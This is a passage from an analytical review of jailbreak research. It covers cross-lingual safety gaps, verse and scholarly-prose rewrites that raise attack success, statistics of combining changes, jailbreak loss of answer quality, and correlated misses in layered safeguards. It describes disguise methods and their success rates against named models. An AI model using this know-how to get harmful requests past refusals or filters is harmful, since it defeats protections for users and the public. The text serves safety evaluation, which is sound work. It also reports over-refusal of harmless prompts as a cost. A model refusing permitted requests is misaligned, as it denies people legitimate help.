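These figures probably understate how well the guard models do their normal job, which is to judge requests to a chatbot rather than hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for Tuteliq, a company that builds its own safety systems. Both points affect the comparison between languages less, because most kinds of test sentence were the same in every language. Only the English set, however, included reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs.

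### Trained refusal across languages

Trained refusal used to be much weaker outside English. Sabadin and colleagues cite 2023 work by other researchers in which translating harmful English requests into languages with little training data raised the success rate against GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%.

That figure no longer describes the strongest models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared the safety of 14 models on 670 English prompts and on 2,680 prompts in four languages, where 1.00 is the safest possible score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. The other twelve scored 0.03 lower on the multilingual set on average, though three of them scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. The multilingual set seems to include the English prompts, which would make the drops look smaller. If it does, and the four languages count equally, Gemini 2.5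 Flash scored about 0.49 on the other three languages, a drop of 0.16.

Smaller models and languages with fewer resources still show a safety gap between English and other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the open model Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. The rates ran from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali, but that difference is only three answers, which is weak evidence of which language is riskier. Software did both the translation and the labelling, so some of the 35 may be errors.

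A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in another language because the request does not trigger its refusal mechanism. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal activations on harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, less than 10% of the refusal signal found in English remained. The paper suggests that the models represent the harmful concepts but do not connect them to refusal. This would resemble the separation between recognising harm and refusing it that researchers found with grammatical changes. The paper's evidence that the models represent these concepts is weaker. It found that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the prompts had highly similar representations, but this can happen without the model understanding either version as well as it would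 in English.

Translation can also make an attack less effective. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate 1,235 adversarial prompts into Korean, and for some prompts also replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones. The models generally gave less harmful answers in Korean. When the team removed the jailbreak framing, closed models still gave slightly less harmful answers in Korean, but open models gave more harmful ones. Part of the original difference therefore came from jailbreak wording that worked better in English. A test that only translates English jailbreaks may underestimate the risk from people who write jailbreaks in their own language.

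Models are also inconsistent when they judge safety instead of answering prompts. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as guard models in 18 languages. GPT-5.2 scored 77.5% and none of the others exceeded 67%. In a separate test of the models' own answers, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely to one attack 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese, the most extreme case the report describes.

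Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found in *IndicSafe* that safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means that all twelve have to match, the figure sounds worse than it is, because a model that was safe 85% of the time in each language, independently, would be safe in all twelve only 14% of the time. Some models refused harmless prompts in less common scripts, and others failed to flag unsafe answers.

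### Verse

Rewriting a request as verse changes its register but not its language. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models from nine providers in two ways. They first wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, in English and Italian, and the models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time on average. The paper reports no results for prose versions of those 20 requests, so the 62% figure alone does not show how much the verse contributed.

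The second, more informative test used the model DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, into verse. Average attack success rose from 8.08% for the original prose to 43.07% for the verse, and it rose by at least 24 percentage points in each of the benchmark's 12 categories of harm. The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% on DeepSeek's models, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% on OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% on Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, so "universal" in the title is an overstatement.

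Three language models graded the answers, and people checked a sample, with strong agreement. All three graders were also among the models tested, and DeepSeek-R1 had also written the verse. This overlap probably matters little for an increase of 35 points, but it could affect comparisons between models.

The paper uses verses with metaphor, imagery, rhythm and narrative, but does not establish which of these weakens refusal. Metaphor also replaces the words that normally mark a request as harmful, and their absence may explain some of the effect. As a rough comparison, *SORRY-Bench* found that technical vocabulary alone also made models fulfil more requests, though the increase was smaller and the models were older.

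### Scholarly and literary prose

Members of the same group later extended the idea to other styles. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) contains 7,047 items, again based on AILuminate's harmful prompts. A language model rewrote the prompts in five forms, which draw on the analysis of tales, bureaucratic language, the interpretation of texts, scholastic theology, and stream-of-consciousness memoir. The researchers tested 31 models, sending each item once through the developers' public interfaces.

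The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time. The rewritten versions succeeded from 36.8% of the time for the memoir to about 65% for the theology. The paper gives an overall rate of 55.75% for the rewritten prompts, which is the simple average of the 31 models' rates. It also gives a combined rate of 55.14%. The two figures probably differ because some models have more graded answers than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview the highest, at 81.0%. GPT-5.4 was at 30.2%. The test came too early to include GPT-6 Astra.

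These results show that a low failure rate on plainly worded requests is weak evidence of a low failure rate on the same requests in unfamiliar prose. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from style, because each rewritten prompt also hides its goal inside a scholarly task, such as interpreting a text, whose answer would contain the disallowed content. A model might answer because the prose is unfamiliar, because it fails to detect the goal, or because it follows the instruction to complete the task. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark combines these weaknesses, but they did not test them separately.

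The poetry study started from the same benchmark and tested several of the same models. Models that resisted verse well did much worse when the prompt also set a scholarly task. GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of the converted poems but 55.6% of the humanities prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them to 0.6% of the poems but 25.5% of the humanities prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 failed on 74.5% of the humanities prompts, and an experimental version of it had failed on 71.9% of the poems. The concealed task could explain the worse results, but so could the different styles or the partly different graders. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test the same requests with the style alone, the concealed task alone, and both.

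### What the disguise costs

Wording that hides a request from a filter can also keep the answering model from understanding it. Fillies and colleagues asked models to restore the altered words in sentences. When a single word was replaced with an unfamiliar code word, GPT-4o-mini restored the original only 40% of the time, though it could restore most misspelled words. Code words were therefore best at avoiding detection but also the hardest to understand, and models tend to understand less as changes accumulate. Some of the missed detections may even have been reasonable, because a sentence whose key word is unrecognisable may no longer make a clear false claim.

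The same limit may explain why smaller models within a family often resisted the handwritten poems better. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to two of the 20 poems (10%), GPT-5 mini to one (5%) and GPT-5 nano to none. With so few poems, this order could be due to chance. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to understand the request in the poem, or may refuse anything unusual. If the first explanation is right, some of this resistance will disappear as small models improve.

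An output check is harder to evade with camouflage, because an answer generally has to be clear enough to use. The poetry study did not test any filters after the model, so its success rates may overstate what a user would get past a full safeguard stack. The humanities benchmark gives some indirect evidence that output checks could help. Its three grading models received only the answer, without the prompt, and an answer generally counted as a success only if at least two of them labelled it unsafe. An output check built the same way would therefore have caught most of the successes the benchmark reports. But the graders had instructions to choose "unsafe" when uncertain, and the researchers did not measure how many harmless answers such a check would block.

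## What happens when the changes are combined

Suppose a user knows one way to change a question's grammar and one way to disguise its wording. The user can send a chatbot two messages with one change each, or one message with both. People say that the changes "compound" in either case. They may mean that more attempts give more chances of success, that a message with both changes succeeds more often than a message with one, or that the changes reinforce each other, so that a message with both succeeds more often than expected from their separate effects. Reinforcement is the hardest of these claims to establish because it requires estimating the expected success rate and comparing the actual rate with it.

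### Separate tries

If message *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", so this is the earlier calculation for repeated attempts, except that each message has its own chance of success. If two changes each succeed 15% of the time and are sent in separate messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28%. This figure doesn't measure how the changes affect each other, because neither message contains both.

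Independence is a strong assumption, since some requests are easier to get answered than others. The total could range from 15%, if the two changes worked on exactly the same requests, to 30%, if they never worked on the same request. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range.

An attacker who can choose from many methods has a high chance of success. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tried 28 attack methods, including several compositions, on 32 harmful prompts. The best method succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude v1.3, but for every prompt, at least one of the 28 worked on each model. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are only of historical interest.

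### A model for two changes in one message

A composed message is a single attempt, so it needs a different prediction. Adding percentages doesn't work in general: if each change raised success from 5% to 60%, the sum would predict 115%. Statisticians usually avoid this problem by working with odds, p/(1 − p), and taking their logarithm, which can have any value. Let G be 1 if the message contains the grammatical change and 0 if it does not, and let W do the same for the change of wording. The model is then

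log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁G + b₂W + cGW

The constant a sets the success rate of the plain request, b₁ and b₂ give the effect of each change alone, and c is the interaction, which applies only when both changes are present. If c is zero, each change multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whether or not the other is present. The changes reinforce each other if c is positive, and interfere or overlap if it is negative.

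Suppose a plain request succeeds 5% of the time, and either of two changes alone raises this to 15%. Each change then raises the odds of success from 0.053 to 0.176, a factor of about 3.35. If the changes do not interact, using both multiplies the original odds by 3.35 twice, which gives odds of 0.59 and a success rate of about 37%.

The composed message therefore succeeds more often than two separate tries (37% against 28%), even without reinforcement. The second change adds more percentage points than the first (22 against 10), which is easy to mistake for reinforcement. On this scale, only a composed rate above 37% would indicate reinforcement. A rate of 50%, for example, would make c about 0.5 and multiply the odds by a further 1.7. A rate of 28% would make c about −0.4.

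Whether the changes appear to reinforce or interfere with each other can depend on the scale used. Adding percentage points gives a prediction of 25% for the composed message, so a result of 30% would count as reinforcement, but the same result would count as interference on the log-odds scale. The log-odds scale roughly suits a safeguard that adds up evidence of harm and blocks messages above a threshold, because each change then removes a fixed amount of evidence. Other safeguards may work differently, so anyone who claims reinforcement should state the scale.

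Averages can also mislead. Suppose that half of the test requests never succeed, while the other half succeed 10% of the time when plain and 30% of the time with either change. The averages are again 5% and 15%. With no interaction, the easier half would succeed 62% of the time with both changes, for an overall average of 31%. An analyst applying the model to the averages would expect 37% and wrongly conclude that the changes interfered. Researchers can reduce this error by testing the same requests in every condition and accounting for differences between requests in the analysis.

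### Why the changes might reinforce each other

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, and both suggest how changes could reinforce each other. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by ignoring an instruction that looks harmless. The library's chatbot would face a similar conflict if a reader asked for a complete table of the characters and where each one is on the last page, because the table would have to show that the gardener is in prison.

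To check whether the attacks worked because of the conflict or just because they added instructions to a request, the team replaced the instructions in two attacks with control versions that created little or no conflict. Success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other.

The second explanation is mismatched generalisation, which means that a model can handle kinds of text its safety training never covered, such as unfamiliar tenses and verse. Combining two changes can take a message further outside the safety training than either change does alone. Ten grammatical forms and ten kinds of camouflage give 20 single changes but 100 pairs, so a developer who has added examples of all 20 may still have covered none of the pairs.

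Whether this makes a composed message more likely to succeed depends on how a safeguard combines its cues. In the library example, the word list still blocks the embedded question about who "stole" the painting, and the classifier may still block the euphemism about the vanishing canvas. The message with both changes contains nothing that either filter detects. Because each filter catches the change that the other misses, one change has little effect and two have a large one, which makes c positive.

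The opposite happens when a safeguard blocks a message only if two cues are both present. Either change is then enough to get past it, and adding the other makes little difference. Klerings and colleagues call the joint effect of commanding form and harmful content on refusal a "soft AND-gate". If camouflage weakens the signal of harmful content, their description suggests that camouflage and a change of grammar would overlap more than they reinforce each other. But they did not vary the wording of requests, and the gate could be soft enough that the two effects roughly add, with c near zero.

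Theory therefore does not determine the sign of c. Wei and colleagues reported enough results for a rough calculation with three changes, although none was grammatical. Two exploited competing objectives and the third encoded the text. The table compares the observed rates with the rates the two formulas predict.

| | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| First change alone | 22% | 0% |
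| Second change alone | 25% | 16% |
| Third change alone | 34% | 38% |
| Predicted: three separate, independent tries | 61% | 48% |
| Predicted: one composed message, no interaction | 98% | Not calculable |
| Observed: one composed message | 56% | 66% |

On GPT-4, the composed message succeeded more often than any single change, but slightly less often than three separate tries and far less often than the predicted 98%. GPT-4 refused 34% of the composed prompts and gave an unclear response to only 9%, so failure to understand the message explains little of the shortfall. Overlap between the changes and differences between requests may help explain it. The 98% prediction is also fragile because it depends on the success rate of plain prompts, and only one of 32 succeeded. If three had succeeded, the prediction would be about 82%.

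On Claude v1.3, the combined message did better than three independent tries would have, even though one of its ingredients never succeeded alone. This looks more like reinforcement, but the log-odds model can't be used to confirm it, because that ingredient's odds of success were zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding further changes raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 56% to 69% and then to 94%. On Claude, the rate rose from 66% to 84%, then fell by one prompt to 81%. Combining changes clearly helped the attack on both models, but the size and perhaps the sign of the interaction differed.

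### Do different changes act on different features?

Research on models' internal activations might also help predict the effect of combining changes. If two changes act on different features, their effects could add up on the log-odds scale. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes to predict whether each of five open models would comply, using only the model's activations on the prompt.

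The probes were at least 70% accurate on every model, and over 80% accurate on three, when tested on attack methods they had been trained on. They did much worse on a method that Kirch and colleagues had left out of the training. Average accuracy on that method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and exceeded 65% only on Ministral 8B. The researchers concluded that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

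That conclusion is compatible with additive effects but does not establish them. The team tested whether a probe transfers from one method to another, not what happens when someone adds a second change to a message. A probe trained on one of two distinct features would fail to detect the other however the model combined them, but c would be zero if the features contributed to a sum, negative if the model refused only when both were present, and positive if it refused when either was present.

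The transfer failures might also have a simpler cause, which is that the probes learned to recognise each attack method and how often it succeeds. That would not help with a new method. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the features the probes found have some causal influence on refusal. When Kirch and colleagues pushed activations in the direction that their most effective probes associated with success, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 4.8%. They also accept that there may be universal features that their probes could not detect.

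A better test would measure how each change alone shifts the model's activations, then check whether a message with both changes shifts them by the sum of the two. Even if the shifts added up exactly, the test would not show how the model turns those activations into a refusal.

### Passing the safeguards and being understood

A disguised request succeeds only if it passes the safeguards and the answering model works out what it is asking for. In symbols,

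P(success) = P(passes) × P(understood, given that it passes)

More changes may make a request more likely to pass the safeguards but less likely to be understood by the answering model. The next table continues the earlier example, in which each change multiplies the odds of passing by 3.35 and the changes do not interact. The figures for understanding are invented, with one set for a weaker answering model and one for a stronger one.

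| Changes in the message | Passes | Weaker model understands | Success, weaker model | Stronger model understands | Success, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 15% | 95% | 14% | 99% | 15% |
| 2 | 37% | 80% | 30% | 97% | 36% |
| 3 | 66% | 40% | 27% | 92% | 61% |
| 4 | 87% | 15% | 13% | 80% | 70% |

With the weaker model, success peaks at two changes and then falls, even though the safeguards block fewer messages with each added change. The model's understanding drops faster as changes accumulate because it can often work out one disguised word from the rest of the sentence, but has less context to use when the rest is disguised too. With the stronger model, success does not peak within four changes. An attacker can therefore use more disguise against a more capable model.

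The example also shows how a loss of understanding can look like interference between changes. From the weaker model's first two success rates, the log-odds model would predict 34% for two changes, but the actual rate is 30%. Researchers who recorded only useful answers would estimate a negative interaction, even though the changes did not interfere at the safeguard. To avoid this error, they need to record blocked messages, misunderstood messages and useful answers separately.

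Multiplying an overall pass rate by an overall rate of understanding measured in a separate experiment would overstate success. The answering model's own refusal is one of the safeguards, and a model that fails to understand a request has no basis for refusing it. Some messages therefore pass because the model didn't understand them, which also makes them useless to the sender.

Wei and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted disguised requests better than GPT-4 because it was less able to understand them. For one kind of encoded request, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were unclear, and the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses to the same requests, and 34% of the attacks succeeded. The more elaborate combinations also failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had trouble even with a harmless control request in the same disguise.

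### How much quality the answers lose

Understanding is a matter of degree, and a model may grasp a disguised request but answer it badly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a score that takes account of both willingness and ability:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If the library's chatbot revealed only that "someone close to the house" took the painting, "refused" would be 0. With ratings of 0.25 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing, the answer would score 0.5.

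The team had tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into a language with little training data worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Most of the answers were empty or incoherent. To test whether jailbreaks reduce a model's ability in general, they applied 37 methods in two settings where refusal could not affect the result. They sent forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and harmless multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o. In both settings, the methods that most increased compliance in safety-trained models tended to lower the quality of answers.

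Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss against questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures only how good the answers are. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and a tax of 91% would leave it with about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, methods that obtained an answer more than 99% of the time still reduced accuracy by up to 26%. A method's success rate had no clear relation to its tax.

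The highest taxes, or losses of accuracy, came from methods in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Such rewriting had been among the most effective approaches in the tests by Souly and colleagues, but those tests used different tasks and a different way of scoring. They scored answers for being specific and convincing, so a wrong answer could score high, whereas a mathematics problem has one right answer. Rewriting can also drop information that the problem needs, so a model may answer wrongly even though it understood the new version. The team that measured the taxes tried to limit this by instructing the rewriting model not to change the question.

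Researchers disagree about whether better models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss was no smaller for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion-parameter version. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five benchmarks of harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%.

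The two studies used different attacks and models, which probably explains much of their disagreement. The Llama models differ in size but belong to one generation, while the Claude models range from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6. The best result also used extended reasoning. The Anthropic team reported the best of ten ways of putting each question to the model, so their figures apply to a persistent attacker and understate the loss a casual one would suffer. Most of their jailbreaks use fixed ciphers or templates, from which a capable model can recover the original question. The 2026 result is the better guide to the strongest current models, though it covers only one company's models and depends on harmless questions being a fair substitute for harmful ones.

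The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the type of disguise. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Losses from the other nine fell to single digits from Sonnet 4 onwards. Zhu and colleagues also found that the loss tended to rise with the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the question, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match in order). A change of tense or a euphemism adds few tokens, so if the pattern extends to such changes, combining them should reduce a strong model's accuracy only slightly. However, none of the 28 jailbreaks was a simple change of grammar, and a short code word can be harder to understand than a long paraphrase.

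Performance still fell more on difficult tasks. Across the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test of a longer task with several steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals by 40% on average. This pattern fits the earlier finding by Cunningham and colleagues that two elaborate disguises cut accuracy on hard science questions by a third or more.

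These losses in performance offer weak protection, because an attacker can look for a method that avoids them. One automatically optimised attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on at least 92% of 25 harmful prompts while reducing performance by less than 5%. The team advises developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### The missing experiment

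A few studies report that combined attacks work much better than single ones, but such comparisons rarely include the data needed to apply the interaction model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, succeeded 14.3% of the time with a single technique and 71.4% with a combination.

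Those percentages equal one seventh and five sevenths. The team describes 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, but the results table gives the number of categories in which an attack succeeded, so the effective sample may be seven. If the seven cases in each condition were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. With 70 prompts in each condition, such a difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Either way, how the techniques interact remains unknown, because the team gives no success rate for plain requests and tested only one of the three techniques alone.

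No known published experiment tests changes of grammar and wording both separately and together. Such an experiment would present each request in four versions: plain, with the grammatical change, with the change of wording, and with both. Klerings and colleagues varied only grammar, and Fillies and colleagues varied only wording. The poetry and humanities studies changed grammar, vocabulary and style together without testing each alone. It is a reasonable hypothesis that changes of grammar and wording reinforce each other, but it has not been tested directly.

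The library can easily write all four versions of its question, but English doesn't allow every combination of changes. It has no past-tense command, for instance, so researchers can compare past and present only in questions and statements. They would also have to confirm that the version with combined changes is still the same request. One way is to make the same changes to harmless questions and check whether the model still answers them correctly.

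Sample size is a bigger obstacle, because an interaction is much harder to measure than the effect of a single change. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pilot on Claude Haiku 4.5 that compared how a persuasion technique affected two classes of request, with 25 requests in each class and ten repetitions per condition. The effects differed by 19.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.2 to +40.8, so the data were compatible with no interaction or a very large one.

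The same problem would affect the example of 5%, 15% and 15%. With 100 independent requests in each of the four conditions, any composed rate between about 14% and 68% would be statistically compatible with no interaction. Researchers would need nearly 1,200 requests per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a composed rate of 50% from the predicted 37%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the plain and singly changed requests, because so few of them succeed. Using the same requests in every condition would probably reduce the number needed. Klerings and colleagues had 100 harmful requests, which is too few, but the 1,200 prompts in the poetry study would be about enough.

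## Why several layers can miss the same message

A disguised message has to get past every layer of a safeguard stack, so its chance of success depends on how often the layers miss the same messages. Developers stack layers because they expect this to happen rarely. The actual rate depends on the layers, the messages, and whether the tester attacks the layers separately or together.

### The argument for layering

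In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, that probability is 10%, and nine of them add no protection. Safety engineers often picture layered defences as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

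Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same multiplication to a chatbot, using invented figures. If the model refuses 60% of attacks of one kind, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of those attacks succeed.

Real layers usually fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful messages that two layers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same messages. The share that both miss is

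p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the prediction if the layers fail independently, and the second corrects it for correlation between their failures. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two layers and any set of messages, whatever makes the layers fail.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of messages. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, then 1% of messages get past both. If ρ is 0.43, the share is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. The second layer then catches only about half of the messages that pass the first, instead of 90%.

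Two layers can have correlated misses without sharing a design flaw. Suppose that one message in ten is hard to classify, and that each layer misses 70% of the hard messages but only one in thirty of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all messages. If their misses are independent within each group, both layers miss 49% of the hard messages and about 0.1% of the easy ones, or about 5% of all messages. That is five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates, and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is about 0.44. A high correlation therefore can't show whether two layers share a weakness or some messages are hard for any layer to classify.

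The formula covers only two layers. With three or more, the correlations between pairs of layers do not determine how often all the layers miss the same message, so testers have to count those cases directly.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They attacked each one with an automated search that adapted its prompts to that safeguard. The team ran the test three times, with different random starting points, on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They then repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, another open model from 2023, which refuses much more readily.

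Two of the safeguards are filters that look for improbable text or unusual tokens. Two are probes, one early in the network and one in the middle. Another is a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The last two don't block anything themselves. One adds a prompt that encourages the model to refuse. The other gets answers to several altered copies of the user's prompt and returns one from the majority, whether the majority refuses or complies.

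The table shows how each safeguard did on Vicuna. The 800 adapted prompts are the final results of eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model.

| Safeguard | Attack success | Adapted prompts blocked, of 800 | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 0 | 8% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 7 | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 0 | 15% |
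| Middle probe | 73% | 30 | 26% |
| Added refusal prompt | 75% | – | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | – | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 786 | 26% |

The guard model made a large difference and the vote made a modest one. The other five safeguards left attack success about the same as with no safeguard. The automatic grader's errors are too small to explain the gap between 3% and 74%.

Some of the weak layers do much better against other attacks. The improbable-text filter blocked none of the fluent prompts but blocked every prompt containing a machine-generated string of odd characters. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form. A tester who used only those attacks would have thought the stack was much stronger.

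### Are the same requests vulnerable?

Alotaibi and colleagues separated three questions that are easy to confuse: whether two layers are vulnerable on the same requests, whether they miss the same prompt, and how often an attack gets through the whole stack.

To answer the first question, they attacked each layer separately and recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded. The search could use a different prompt against each layer for the same request. With the guard model excluded, the correlations for the 15 pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the layers share blind spots.

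The control experiment undermines that reading. The team attacked the undefended model three times, and the average correlation between runs was 0.62. No safeguard was present, so shared weaknesses between safeguards could not have caused this. The runs agreed because the model complies with some requests more readily than others. Only five of the 15 pairs had a correlation above 0.62. The highest exceeded it by 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 between the highest and lowest of the three estimates averaged to get 0.62.

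The difficulty of the requests explains most of the correlation between layers. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. In a separate statistical model, difficulty accounted for 83% of the original correlation.

An earlier version of the paper argued that the layers fail together through a shared mechanism, because they all surround the same model. The revised version corrects a flaw in how the earlier searches were randomised and no longer makes this claim. Its results don't support the explanation, but they don't rule it out either. Testing it would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

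The results also do not show that the layers are independent, since a correlation of 0.6 is well above zero. The comparison was also unlikely to reveal a shared weakness on Vicuna, because most of the layers barely affected the attack. Testing two layers that block nothing is much like attacking the undefended model twice, so their correlation should be close to the control's.

On Llama-2 the control was too unstable to use. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the three correlations between runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. The results appeared to confirm those from Vicuna after two runs, but no longer did after the third.

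### Do the layers miss the same prompt?

In a deployed stack, every layer receives the same prompt. The team therefore tested each safeguard and the undefended model on all 800 adapted prompts. They did this for only one of the three runs, so they could not estimate random variation in these results.

The improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Each passed on the model's own answer all 800 times, so their results also matched those of the undefended model exactly. Without that comparison, a tester could wrongly conclude that the two filters share the same blind spots.

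In the separate attacks, the guard model's correlations with the other layers were only 0.01 to 0.11, mainly because it blocked almost everything and so had few misses to compare. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that it misses different messages from the other layers.

Counting blocked prompts can also mislead. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 adapted prompts, but results with and without the probe were almost the same (correlation 0.965) because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded without it.

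### Attacking the whole stack

A developer mainly needs to know how often an attack gets past the combined layers. The guard model largely determined the results of the full seven-layer stack, so the team also tested the other six layers without it.

Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates predicts that about 14% of requests get through. This is far too low, partly because the layers tend to miss the same requests. Also, each rate measures a layer together with the model behind it, so multiplying the rates counts the model's own refusals six times.

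Alotaibi and colleagues made a more careful prediction by counting the requests that had succeeded against every layer when they attacked the layers separately. This method allows for overlap between the layers, and it predicted a 47% success rate. When the search attacked the six layers as one stack, it succeeded on 57% of requests.

| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured | Best layer alone |
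|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, no guard model, Vicuna | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two probes, Vicuna | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Six layers, no guard model, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The six-layer stack on Vicuna did better than its best single layer, though their 95% confidence intervals overlap. None of the four pairs of layers the team tested on Vicuna did better than the stronger layer in the pair, and the six-layer stack on Llama-2 did no better than its best single layer. With the guard model in place, the attack succeeded too rarely for the test to distinguish the full stack from the guard model alone.

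The researchers attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers, but chance in the search could account for much of it. A request counts in the prediction only if every separate search succeeds, so one unlucky search excludes it. By the formula for two layers, two runs against the undefended model, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67%. The prediction would then be seven points too low even without safeguards, and the gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points. With six searches, it is more likely that at least one will be unlucky.

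Whichever explanation is right, testing layers separately can overstate the strength of the stack. It did so in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The study used only two kinds of search, and an attacker who worked through the layers in stages might do even better.

### The cost to harmless requests

Any layer in a stack can block a message, so false refusals build up as developers add layers. If layer *i* wrongly refuses a share fᵢ of harmless requests and the refusals are independent, the stack refuses a share 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ) of them. Two layers that refuse the same harmless requests block fewer in total than two that refuse different ones. The correlation that makes a second layer less useful against attacks can therefore also reduce the number of false refusals it adds.

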